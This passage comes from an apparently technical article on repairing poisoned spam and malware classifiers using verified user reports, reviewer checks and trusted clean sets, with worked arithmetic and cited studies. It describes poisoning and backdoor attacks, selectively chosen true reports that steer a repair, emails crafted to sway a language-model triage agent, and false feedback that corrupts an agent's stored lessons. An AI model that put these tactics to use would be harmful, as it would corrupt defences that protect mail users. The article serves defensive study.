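All of these users had sent at least 50 reports, and the saving is much smaller for new accounts. The system tests, on average, about seven of a truthful user's first ten flags. An attacker therefore cannot get more false flags accepted by opening new accounts, but can still flood the reviewer with flags. Sandler and Muthukrishnan suggest that future methods could group users with similar histories, so that an occasional reporter does not have to build up a record alone.

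An administrator repairing a classifier probably should not accept any report untested, because the repair treats every label in the oracle dataset as true. The version that either tests or rejects each report would work better here. The reviewer would read every report before it entered the oracle dataset, and the system would discard some reports from people who are usually wrong. This version would save the reviewer little time on accurate reporters, because each confirmed error raises the testing probability again.

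### A few trusted checks on many untrusted ratings

Trusted checks can also show which groups of people to believe. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. The manager assigns each rater a random selection of items and personally rates a few. The reliable raters roughly agree with the manager and make independent mistakes. The others may collude, and may know how the reliable raters behave.

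The reliable raters can be a minority. If they are 30% of the total, they form a cluster of that size because they largely agree with each other, and there can be at most three separate clusters that large. The manager can compare each cluster with a few ratings of his own and choose the best match. Without the manager's ratings, the problem would be unsolvable, because a group of attackers could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but apply it to the wrong items. In practice, two raters rarely rate the same item, so the algorithm finds the clusters by estimating the missing ratings from the pattern of the whole table.

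Let α now be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items the manager wants to select, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the method succeeds with at least 99% probability if each rater judges on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the manager judges on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number depends on how many raters there are.

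The number of items to judge can still be very large. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are wanted and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the formulas give 160,000 items per rater and about 740 for the manager, ignoring constant factors. The manager's share is feasible, but no volunteer will judge 160,000 emails. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, so the result is more useful as evidence that the problem can be solved than as a practical method.

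The guarantee also depends on assigning items at random, so it does not cover people who press a report button, since they choose what to report. It better suits polls like those in Microsoft's patent, where the system picks the messages. Random assignment also prevents an attacker from choosing which errors the operator hears about.

Tschiatschek and colleagues use flags that users voluntarily place on news stories they think are fake. Their algorithm, Detective, chooses a few stories each day for an expert to check, and the network removes those the expert finds to be fake. Detective uses the expert's verdicts to estimate how often each user flags fake stories and how often they flag genuine ones.

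Suppose that 1% of stories are fake, and that a user flags 20% of the fake stories she sees and 1% of the genuine ones. She is 20 times as likely to flag a fake story as a genuine one, so her flag raises the probability that a story is fake from 1% to about 17%. If a second user with the same record flags it independently, the probability rises to about 80%. A flag from a user who is equally likely to flag fake and genuine stories doesn't change that probability. The system can also learn from a user who consistently lies. If he is 20 times as likely to flag a genuine story as a fake one, his flag is evidence that the story is genuine.

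Detective chooses which stories the expert checks. Checking a story that is probably fake and about to spread protects the most readers, but checking a less urgent one may reveal more about the users who flagged it. To balance the two, the algorithm draws a random estimate of each user's accuracy from the range consistent with the evidence, then chooses stories as if the estimates were correct. The estimates vary widely for users with little evidence about them, so the algorithm sometimes relies on these users and learns from the result.

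The model assumes fixed rates for each user, however, so it does not fit an account that behaves well for months and then turns malicious. Detective would keep treating such an account as reliable until enough of the expert's verdicts contradicted it. Sandler and Muthukrishnan's method would usually respond faster because it reacts to a single caught lie.

### Blocking people who file false reports

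Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must first warn them, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It must decide each case individually.

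The article concerns notices of illegal content and complaints about a platform's decisions, so it would not normally cover reports of a spam filter's mistakes, but it is still a sensible model for them. The word "manifestly" protects people who are honestly mistaken, as many of the employees in the study by Lain and colleagues were. A temporary suspension also suits hijacked accounts, whose owners may have done nothing wrong and may send useful reports once they regain access.

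The administrator should also be careful about whom to blame. Bursztein writes that attackers have often given fake support to legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get innocent people punished. So a thousand false "not spam" votes for a company's mail do not prove that the company arranged them.

### True reports chosen to mislead

Cao and colleagues claim that false reports cannot influence KARMA, because the administrator removes them before the search begins. If the administrator never makes a mistake, this is true of the contents of the oracle dataset. But false reports can still delay true ones, as flooding does. The administrator also checks only that each reported message was misclassified, not that the reported messages are typical of the filter's errors.

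The errors in the oracle dataset guide KARMA's search, so whoever chooses them influences which training samples it finds. Even honest reporters send a biased selection of errors, but a malicious reporter can choose how it is biased.

In an invented example, type A mail makes up 1% of a filter's traffic, and the filter misclassifies 60% of it. Type B makes up 20%, and the filter misclassifies 2%. An attacker reports many errors on type A, all of them real. The resulting repair cuts the error rate on type A to 10% but raises the rate on type B to 6%. In 10,000 messages, assuming a 1% error rate on all other mail, the errors are as follows.

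| Mail | Messages | Errors before repair | Errors after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Type B | 2,000 | 40 | 120 |
| Other | 7,900 | 79 | 79 |
| All | 10,000 | 179 | 209 |

The filter now makes 30 more errors, so its accuracy has fallen by 0.3 percentage points. On the oracle dataset, however, it appears to have improved. Suppose the dataset contains 90 verified type A errors and 10 correctly classified type B messages, so the filter's accuracy on it is 10% before the repair. If the repair corrects five out of six type A errors and creates no new ones, it fixes 75 of the 90 and probably breaks none of the 10, so accuracy rises to about 85%.

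Reporter reputation doesn't protect against this attack, because an attacker who has never sent a false report would have an excellent score. Article 23 and similar rules don't help either, because the reports are well founded.

The reviewer's second check, on the cause set, is harder for the attacker to get past. To damage type B, the repair would probably have to remove legitimate training samples that the filter needs, and a careful reviewer should refuse to remove them. The attack is most dangerous when the administrator skips this check or when legitimate samples look suspicious. A less ambitious attacker who has planted two batches of poison could report only the errors that one batch causes. The administrator may then spend the available time on that batch and leave the other in the training set.

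There is little evidence on how well selective reporting would work in practice. Cao and colleagues evaluated KARMA against 95 attacks that tamper with the training data, but they discuss malicious users only as a source of false reports. Zheleva and colleagues simulated spammers who file true reports, but only to gain trust, and that system has no training data to repair.

Some ordinary precautions should limit the damage. Bursztein recommends restricting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further example from the same user. This works against an attacker with one account, but not against one with many. The administrator can also compare the oracle dataset with the filter's traffic. In the example, type A makes up 90% of the oracle dataset but only 1% of the mail, which is at least a reason to ask who sent the reports and why.

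Bursztein also recommends testing every new classifier on a fixed set of representative content before deploying it. The set has to be large to reveal a loss of 0.3 points. On 1,000 messages, the repair in the example would correct about 5 errors and introduce about 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 10,000 messages, it would correct about 50 and introduce about 80, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

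## The trusted reviewer and the reviewer's mistakes

Reputation scores and spot checks only determine which reports the reviewer reads. The repair still depends on the reviewer judging those reports correctly.

Cao and colleagues assume that every message in the oracle dataset has its correct label. KARMA looks for removals that improve accuracy on that dataset, so a wrong verdict from the reviewer makes it look for the wrong removals. If the reviewer confirms a false report that an invoice is spam, KARMA searches for training samples whose removal makes the filter block the invoice. The tests of KARMA did not measure how much damage this does, because their labels came from a public email collection rather than from a reviewer who could make mistakes.

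Real reviewers make mistakes. An administrator knows the organisation's mail but may have little time and no training in malware. A panel of experts can outvote a member who makes a mistake, but it costs several times as much, and its members may all make the same mistake. For malware, Cao and colleagues suggest dynamic analysis, in which software runs a suspect program in isolation and records what it does. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, although an attacker can write a program that does nothing harmful when it detects that it is being watched. An AI triage agent, which is a language model with access to security tools, can read far more reports than a person, but it is likely to repeat a mistake on every similar message.

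### Judging reports and judging training samples

Checking reports is usually easier than looking for tampered training samples. Dynamic analysis can show whether a reported program is malicious. It is much less useful for finding tampered training samples, because a malicious program that an attacker crafted to mislead the detector is still malicious, and running it only confirms that its label is right.

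A poisoned sample with a wrong label, such as an ordinary invoice labelled "spam", is fairly easy to spot. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that clean-label poisoning is much harder for professional annotators to spot. They made 16 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. The annotators saw each image with its label and had to say whether the image was clean and matched the label.

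| What the attack changes | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

Annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned. If that rate held for the attacks that changed only the image, they flagged about 14 of the 100 poisoned images in a set and 82 of the 900 clean ones. Removing every flagged image would have cut the poisoned share from 10% to 9.5%. For the attack that changed only labels, the same calculation shows that the share would have fallen from 10% to 1%.

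The results may not carry over to email. Zeng and colleagues used a single collection of pictures, and these are only 32 pixels wide, so the annotators had little detail to examine. An email that contains a whole dictionary would be hard to overlook. The attack emails in KARMA's tests were shorter, at 1,000 to 2,000 words, but would probably still look odd. A message for a focused attack could pass more easily as ordinary spam.

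A reviewer who inspects a cause set also has some help that the annotators lacked, because KARMA groups similar samples and links them to the errors that disappear when it removes the samples. Forty near-identical messages from one sender are more suspicious together than any of them is alone. Zeng and colleagues did not test this kind of inspection.

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argue that verifying a clean-label image takes deliberate scrutiny, and that the work grows in proportion to the number of images. Their method therefore has a forensic expert judge only a few samples, then flags other training images that resemble the confirmed poison. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each test of attacks that needed no trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The method still assumes that the expert's verdicts are correct.

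### What a small error rate does

Suppose users send 10,000 reports, of which 30% are true, and the reviewer misjudges 5% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. The reviewer accepts 2,850 of the 3,000 true reports and 350 of the 7,000 false ones, so 11% of the 3,200 accepted reports are false.

Now suppose an attacker adds 20,000 false reports, and the reviewer somehow reads them all with the same care.

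| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| True reports accepted | 2,850 | 2,850 |
| False reports accepted | 350 | 1,350 |
| False share of accepted reports | 11% | 32% |

The reviewer is as accurate as before, but almost a third of the accepted reports are now false. In general, if a share p of the reports is true and the reviewer errs at rate e in both directions, the false share of the accepted reports is

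e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p]

When p equals e, this is one half. So if only one report in 20 is true, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will build an oracle dataset in which half of the reported errors are not errors.

Even professionals may not reach 95%. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked security analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Analysts working without AI help caught 79% of the malicious emails but called about 35% of the harmless ones malicious. At those rates, the reviewer in the example would accept 2,370 true reports and 2,450 false ones, even without an attack. The payment scheme probably encouraged some false alarms, because analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email. An analyst who thought an email had a 25% chance of being malicious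 would earn more points on average by calling it malicious.

The scoring makes sense for a security team, since a missed attack can be very expensive. For an administrator building an oracle dataset, however, accepting a false report is worse than rejecting a true one. A false report puts a wrong label into the data that guides the repair, whereas rejecting a true report loses only one piece of evidence, and other reports may show the same error. The reviewer should therefore be stricter about accepting reports here than in ordinary security work.

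### Second readings, samples and test cases

The administrator can be stricter by having a second person read each accepted report and keeping only those that both readers accept. In the example without an attack, this adds 3,200 readings to the original 10,000. If the second reader also errs 5% of the time, independently of the first, the number of false reports falls from 350 to about 18, or 0.6% of those accepted. The second reader also rejects about 142 more true reports.

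Bono's unaided analysts took about 2.3 minutes per email. The paper labels the times as seconds, but analysts had to open a folder of files for each email, so the figures are almost certainly minutes. At that speed, the first review would take about 380 hours and the second would add 120.

A second reading helps much less if both readers make the same mistakes. If half of the 350 false reports would fool any reader, about 180 pass the second reading and make up 6% of the accepted reports. A second reader with different training or tools therefore helps more than one from the same team.

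If a full second reading is too expensive, a senior expert can recheck a random sample. A sample of 200 accepted reports would contain about 22 false ones on average, though anything from 13 to 31 would not be unusual. The administrator would learn that roughly 7% to 15% of accepted reports are false, but about 330 false reports would remain in the dataset. To estimate how many true reports the reviewer rejected, the expert would also have to sample the rejected reports. Only 150 of those 6,800 are true, so a sample of 200 would contain about four.

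The administrator can also test reviewers with cases whose answers are already known, as Microsoft's polling patent does with voters. This measures each reviewer separately and doesn't require an expert to recheck the work. A hundred test cases add only 1% to the reading, plus the work of preparing them. But a reviewer with a 5% error rate could easily get from 2 to 9 of them wrong, so a hundred cases cannot reliably distinguish that reviewer from one with a 10% error rate. And because test cases resemble attacks the administrator already knows about, a reviewer can pass them all and still miss a new attack.

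A reviewer can avoid some mistakes if allowed to leave a case undecided. Microsoft's *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365*, a guide to the verdicts customers receive on mail they submit, includes the result "Unknown". One listed reason for this result is that analysts interpreted the item differently. An administrator can leave such messages out of the oracle dataset, which then contains less evidence.

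### Labels on which honest people differ

The arithmetic above assumes that each report is either true or false. This assumption fails for gray mail, such as a newsletter that one reader wants and another calls spam. The reviewer can't determine which reader is right from expertise alone, because the correct label depends on what the filter is for.

If each user has a personal filter, the correct label is the one that user wants. The administrator can then adjust that user's filter without changing the shared training data.

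A shared filter makes the same decision for everyone, so when recipients disagree about a newsletter, it will be wrong for some of them. If 60 of 100 recipients want the newsletter, delivering it causes 40 errors and blocking it causes 60. Following the majority gives the fewest errors, but the errors may not be equally bad. If losing a wanted newsletter is five times as bad as receiving an unwanted one, the filter should deliver it whenever more than a sixth of recipients want it.

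An organisation can instead write a rule, for example that a newsletter is legitimate if the recipient signed up and can unsubscribe. The rule then determines the correct label. This makes the reviewer's work easier to check, because two reviewers who know the facts should reach the same verdict. The reviewer will also sometimes reject a report from a user who sincerely doesn't want the mail.

Microsoft avoids part of the problem with a separate verdict, "Bulk", for mail from bulk senders. Each organisation sets a threshold for blocking such mail in its anti-spam policy, so the grader does not have to decide whether anybody wants it. Microsoft (2026) also describes a Promotions folder in Outlook that keeps legitimate bulk mail out of the main inbox without sending it to junk.

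Messages whose labels people disagree about are unreliable for finding poisoned training samples. If the oracle dataset contains a newsletter labelled "spam", KARMA may flag training newsletters that honest people labelled "legitimate". The reviewer would then have to inspect samples that nobody had tampered with. It is probably better to leave the newsletter out of the oracle dataset unless a written rule settles its label.

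### How Microsoft handles reported mail

In organisations that use Microsoft's email service, administrators choose whether user reports go to Microsoft, to a mailbox of their own, or to both. According to Microsoft's *Admin review for user reported messages*, an administrator can mark a reported email as phishing, spam or "no threats found", and the system notifies the user who reported it.

When a customer submits an email, Microsoft checks whether the sender's identity is authentic and examines links and attachments, sometimes by opening them in isolation to see what they do (detonation). Human graders may also read the message. Microsoft also checks whether any settings overrode the filter, such as the user's list of safe senders, which is particularly useful for repair. If a spam message reached the inbox because its sender was on that list, the user is right that it is spam, but the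 filter may have classified it correctly and there may be nothing to fix in the training data.

Human review can reduce privacy. Microsoft warns customers that its staff might read submitted messages and attachments, although it normally doesn't allow staff to read customer data. Customers in US government versions of the service get neither detonation nor human grading, because their data is not allowed to leave the organisation.

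Microsoft has been shifting this work to language models. Pinkston (2025) writes in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* that the company's responses had depended largely on human graders. Their verdicts were inconsistent, he writes, and customers often waited several hours. The new grading system combines language models with older machine-learning models and human review. Pinkston expects faster and better verdicts but gives no error rate for the system.

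Microsoft also sells a Phishing Triage Agent that works through the reports inside a customer's organisation. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025) reports Microsoft's claim that 90% of emails reported as phishing are harmless and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one of them is. Microsoft says the agent closes a report if it classifies the email as a false alarm. If it classifies the email as malicious, it leaves the case open for an analyst and explains its verdict.

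### A trial of the triage agent

Bono's study was a randomised trial of this agent. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the product, but the paper is detailed enough to show where its headline figures come from. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails from a set of 93, of which experts had found 11 to be malicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails the agent had flagged at the front of the queue. A second group got the same order without being told about the agent, and a control group got the emails in random order.

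In the headline results, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall, was 77% higher. Both results assume that analysts read only the emails the agent flags, as they do when they use the product. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to this shorter queue.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails. In the headline calculation, analysts therefore never saw a harmless email and could not raise a false alarm, so their precision was automatically 100%. Bono also gives results for an agent with 80% precision and 80% recall, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. With that agent, analysts would find 5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times if 20% of reports were malicious, and their F1 score would be 48% higher. Their recall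 would be 70%, compared with 79% for the control group, although the difference was not statistically significant. These lower figures seem a better guide to what a customer would get, but Pinkston's announcement quotes the 6.5 and the 77%.

Bono inserted false verdicts with plausible explanations to see whether analysts would notice the agent's mistakes. Analysts who saw a malicious email marked as harmless missed it 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. Analysts who saw a harmless email marked as malicious were wrong 54% of the time, against 48% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

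Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. But the analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails among them, and they will catch none if the agent closes those reports unread. If 118 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and recall, it would close about 24 of the malicious ones. Analysts would catch about 13 of those if they read all of the roughly 880 emails it closed, which a busy security team might reasonably decline to do. For someone repairing a filter, however, those 13 emails may be especially informative, because both the filter and the agent missed them.

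### When the reviewer is a model

Users report missed phishing after the filter has let the email through. If the reviewer is a model that relies on similar training data or the same threat intelligence, it may repeat the filter's mistake and close the report. A second opinion from a person is more likely to be independent, at least if the person has not seen the model's verdict first.

People's mistakes also tend to be more scattered. Suppose 50 employees report copies of the same phishing email. If several analysts judge the copies separately, one of them will probably recognise it. A model may well clear all 50 for the same reason. (A human team that groups the copies and judges them once runs a similar risk, but it can use some of the time it saves for a second reading.)

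A language model reads the text of the email it is judging, so an attacker can also include sentences meant to influence the verdict. Bono's trial does not show how well the agent resists such attempts, because the emails were a random sample of ordinary reports.

Finally, an analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict can explain why, and Microsoft says the agent can store the explanation as a lesson and apply it to similar emails. If the analyst is wrong, the mistake can then affect many reports instead of one. The software checks a new lesson for conflicts with earlier ones, and a security administrator can reject the feedback. Even so, someone can corrupt the reviewer through false feedback, much like the filter it is supposed to help repair.

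### The legal limit on automated review

European law restricts automation in a related kind of review. Article 20 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers users' complaints about an online platform's decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

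Like Article 23, it would not normally apply to a spam filter. But when a classifier removes a post and the post's author complains, the complaint is very similar to a user report. The paragraph does not specify how much checking the staff must do. A platform might show an employee the model's decision and ask them to confirm it, and Bono's results suggest that the employee would miss many of the model's mistakes.

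Platforms reverse their decisions fairly often when users complain. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a personal blog post by Maynard based on the platforms' own reports, gives a rate of 39.1% for 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, including partial reversals. An investigation by the organisation HateAid found lower success rates, which fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026). HateAid was examining how platforms handle illegal content, so its complaints were probably quite different from the average.

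None of these figures is an error rate for the reviewers. A reversal shows that the platform's second decision differed from its first, but either decision could be wrong. To estimate how often the reviewers are wrong, independent experts would have to recheck a random sample of complaints, including those the platforms rejected.

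## The oracle dataset: what goes in and what it can be used for

The reports that the reviewer confirms go into the oracle dataset, a small set of inputs with verified labels, most of them errors. KARMA compares possible repairs by the model's accuracy on this dataset. Cao and colleagues define that accuracy as one minus the share of the items that the model misclassifies:

accuracy = 1 − (misclassified items / all items)

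If the dataset holds 80 verified errors and 20 correctly classified emails, the poisoned filter starts with 20% accuracy on it. If removing a group of training samples corrects 30 errors and creates no new ones, accuracy rises to 50%, which suggests that the group helped cause the errors.

It is easy to confuse the oracle dataset with other data that the administrator keeps.

| | Where the items come from | What a person has checked | Use |
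|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle dataset | Mail that arrived during use, mostly errors | The correct label | Choosing a repair |
| Training set | Mail collected to train the filter | Often nothing | Learning the model |
| Held-out test set | A representative sample of mail | The correct label | Measuring accuracy |
| Verified training samples | The training set | Whether somebody tampered with them | Finding similar samples |

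Samples in the oracle dataset need only correct labels, because the filter does not learn from them. Correct labels are not enough for training data, since a correctly labelled sample can still be poison.

### How Cao and colleagues built theirs

To test KARMA, Cao and colleagues used emails from a public collection, Enron-Spam, instead of real user reports. They took 517,401 emails, used nine tenths of them for training, and set aside half of the rest, 25,870 emails, as the test set. They ran the other half through each poisoned filter and put every misclassified email into the oracle dataset, along with a tenth of the correctly classified ones.

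Because the researchers knew the correct labels, their reports covered every error and none were false. These errors included legitimate mail that had been blocked, which few real users would have seen. Real reports would be fewer and biased towards missed spam.

The poisoned filters also made far more errors than anyone would tolerate in a filter they kept using. The dictionary attacks cut accuracy to between 59.3% and 81.4%, and the mislabelling attacks cut it to between 15.2% and 51%, so each filter misclassified between about 4,800 and 21,900 of the 25,870 emails. An administrator would notice this many errors without a reporting button. The tests therefore provide little evidence about poison that causes only a handful of errors.

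Cao and colleagues put the size of the oracle datasets at roughly 5,000 to 15,000 emails. That is 1.1% to 3.2% of the 465,661 training emails, although they also write that the oracle set is less than 2% of the training data. Even the larger figure looks too low. If a filter has accuracy a, their recipe gives an oracle dataset of

25,870 × (1 − 0.9a)

emails. This comes to about 6,900 for the least damaging attack and 22,300 for the most damaging one, or 1.5% to 4.8% of the training set.

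The dataset's size matters because KARMA's main selling point is how little the reviewer has to read. Bono's analysts needed 2.3 minutes per email. At that rate, checking 15,000 emails would take about 575 hours, and the reviewer would also have to read the reports that turned out to be false.

### Why it makes a poor training set

An oracle dataset makes a poor training set on its own, even if it contains thousands of correctly labelled emails. Cao and colleagues trained filters on five randomly chosen oracle datasets, and all of the filters had an accuracy below 60%. Their explanation is that an oracle dataset covers the misclassified emails well but includes too little of the mail that the old filter classified correctly, so a filter trained on it learns mostly from the old filter's errors.

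Another way to use the oracle dataset is corrective learning, which adds it to the poisoned training data. Accuracy stayed below 70% in all five tests. The poison was still in the training set, and the added emails were too few to outweigh it.

In the invented filter from the first section, for example, "quorum" occurred in 102 of 5,100 spam emails and 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones after the dictionary attack, which gave it a spam score of 0.83. If the administrator adds 200 legitimate emails that the filter had blocked, and ten of them contain the word, the score falls only to 0.78. Unlearning the hundred dictionary emails instead lowers it to 0.09.

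These tests do not rule out corrective learning in general. Cao and colleagues found no earlier work on it and did not know how many correct samples to add. They expected that too few would not overcome the poison and that too many would cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Corrective learning also does not reveal where the poison came from, so the attacker can send more.

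The comparison also omits a fairly obvious alternative, which is to have the reviewer check 10,000 random emails instead of 10,000 reported ones and train a new filter on them. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of that size. The new filter might well beat both of the approaches that failed here, since its training data would be representative, and free of poison if the reviewer could recognise it. But it would lose whatever the old filter had learned from the other 455,000 emails, and it would not identify the attacker either.

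### Why it needs correctly classified emails

Cao and colleagues repeated their tests with oracle datasets that contained only errors. KARMA still found nearly all of the poison, with a true positive rate of 97.4–99.2%, compared with 98.0–99.97% for the usual mixture. But the true negative rate fell from 85.5–94.3% to 79.3–85.7%.

Both ends of the range fell by more than six percentage points, which they describe as a small drop. In a training set with about 460,000 clean emails, each point means that KARMA wrongly flags another 4,600 of them.

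An oracle dataset containing only errors is enough to find poison, because removing the poison corrects them, but it is not enough to protect clean samples. Accuracy on such a dataset starts at zero and cannot fall, so it cannot show that a removal did harm. Suppose a spam filter has been blocking real invoices, and its training set includes genuine spam that imitates invoices. Removing that spam from the training set lets the real invoices through, but also the fake ones. A dataset of errors alone would show only the improvement. If the dataset also contains fake invoices that the filter had correctly blocked, the removal turns them into errors, which lowers the accuracy.

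The usual mixture still undercounts the correct verdicts that a removal breaks, because it contains every error but only a tenth of the correctly classified emails. Suppose a removal corrects 50 errors and breaks 200 correct verdicts in the mail from which the dataset was drawn. Only about 20 of those 200 emails are in the oracle dataset, so the removal seems to reduce errors by 30 when it increases them by 150. Counting each correctly classified email ten times would correct the bias.

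The weighting seems to have done little harm in the tests, where accuracy on the separate test set returned to within about one percentage point of its level before the attack. But the poison in those tests caused thousands of errors, which would hide a good deal of collateral damage. The weighting would probably matter more with weaker poison.

### Correcting labels with trusted items

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses a similar dataset to correct training labels instead of removing samples. Its trusted items are extra inputs, from outside the training set, whose labels an expert has verified. The method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make the trained model classify every trusted item correctly and predict the changed labels. An expert then checks the samples whose labels DUTI changed.

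Trying every combination of labels is impossible even for a few hundred samples, so DUTI allows fractional labels, such as 70% spam and 30% legitimate, and minimises the sum

loss on trusted items + loss on relabelled training set + γ × amount of relabelling

Each loss is an average penalty for wrong predictions, and γ sets the penalty for changing a label. DUTI starts with γ so high that hardly any labels change, then halves it repeatedly until it has flagged more samples than the expert is willing to check. The samples it flags at the highest γ are the most suspect.

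In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 400 images of handwritten digits, 133 of them mislabeled, and used 160 trusted items. DUTI suggested the correct label for more than half of the 133 within its first 200 flags. In two other tests, with 340 loan applications and 1,000 income records, 40 trusted items were enough for DUTI to beat the three methods they compared it with. Though these trusted sets contain few items, they are large relative to the training data, at 4% to 40% of its size. DUTI retrains the model repeatedly, and the version they tested could handle only a few thousand training samples.

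Trusted items help find wrong training labels only if the model misclassifies some of them, which is a good reason to look for items it gets wrong. But an error can also have another cause, such as a gap in the training data, and then every sample that DUTI flags may be correctly labeled.

In DUTI, the expert can attach a level of confidence to each trusted item, so that a doubtful verdict counts for less, whereas KARMA's accuracy formula treats every verdict as equally certain. Confidence levels would be useful in an oracle dataset. However, DUTI suits mislabelling by crowd workers much better than poison in a spam trap, where the labels are already correct.

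### A handful of verified poisons

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from verdicts on the training samples themselves. In the standard set-up for CIFAR-10, an expert has verified 22 training images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. These are far too few to train a classifier to recognise poison, so SAGE compares images instead.

It first trains a neural network on a different image collection to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, in such a way that similar pictures get similar lists. It then compares every unverified training image with the 22 verified ones and estimates the probability that the image is poisoned:

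probability = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ × similarityⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.7 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its own class, and 0.1 to the other 18. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is 78%. Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.6 lowers the estimate to 21%. Small differences in similarity can therefore decide the outcome, so the method depends heavily on how accurately the network measures similarity.

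SAGE found nearly all of the poison in attacks without a trigger. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, though it removed few images in total. It did less well against backdoors, where the trigger worked on 90% to 94% of test images before the defence and still worked on 13% to 46% afterwards.

Han and colleagues also varied the verified set and found that the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. With clean examples from every class, SAGE found most of the remaining poisons from two verified ones and wrongly removed about 200 clean images. With clean examples drawn at random, it needed about five verified poisons and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

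A likely reason is that random draws can miss whole classes. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equally sized classes will miss about one class on average, and clean images from that class will have no clean example nearby as evidence that they are clean. The same reasoning probably applies to the correctly classified emails in an oracle dataset. If none of them are newsletters, the accuracy score won't show whether a repair has broken the filter's handling of newsletters.

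In step 5 of the repair loop, the reviewer produces this kind of evidence by deciding which samples in the cause set are poisoned. The administrator could use those verdicts to look for similar samples that the search missed. But Han and colleagues tested the method only on images, so it would need a new measure of similarity for email.

### When a clean set is not clean

Many other defences against poisoning rely on a small set of samples that the defender believes to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested how well five of these defences work when poisoned or mislabelled samples get into that set.

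| Defence | What the figures measure | Bad samples in the set | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Score for telling poisoned models from clean ones (guessing gives 50%) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | Attacks that still succeed | 8 of 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attacks that still succeed | 30 of 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% |
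| MW-Net | Accuracy of the trained model | 20 of 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Only I-BAU strictly fits Zeng and colleagues' summary of a dramatic decline with less than 1% contamination. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. At 20%, MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy but stayed well above the 70% of a model with no defence.

I-BAU is fragile when its supposedly clean set contains poisoned images. It adds a trigger to some of the images in the set and trains the model to classify them correctly anyway, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Training on poisoned images restores that link.

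A more recent defence can fail with even less contamination. *GARD* (2026) describes a method for removing backdoors from models trained on images and text together, using 20 clean images from each of 1,000 classes. After this treatment, the attack succeeded 0.82% of the time. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised that to 19%, and adding two raised it to 69%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 60% to 61%, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the failure. The poisoned images carried the attacker's target label, so they made up one or two of only about 20 examples of that class.

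New methods still depend on a set assumed to be clean. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives ten clean samples per class as an example, and *SCR* (2026), which looks for poisoned samples in a training set, also needs a small clean set. SAGE needs fewer clean examples than most, but Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of these supposedly clean examples is poisoned.

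META-SIFT, a method proposed by Zeng and colleagues, can select a clean set without relying on annotators. It looks for a split of the training data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other, on the theory that models learn different things from clean and poisoned data. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison under any of the 12 attacks. It could not replace user reports, though, because it gives no information about the deployed model's errors.

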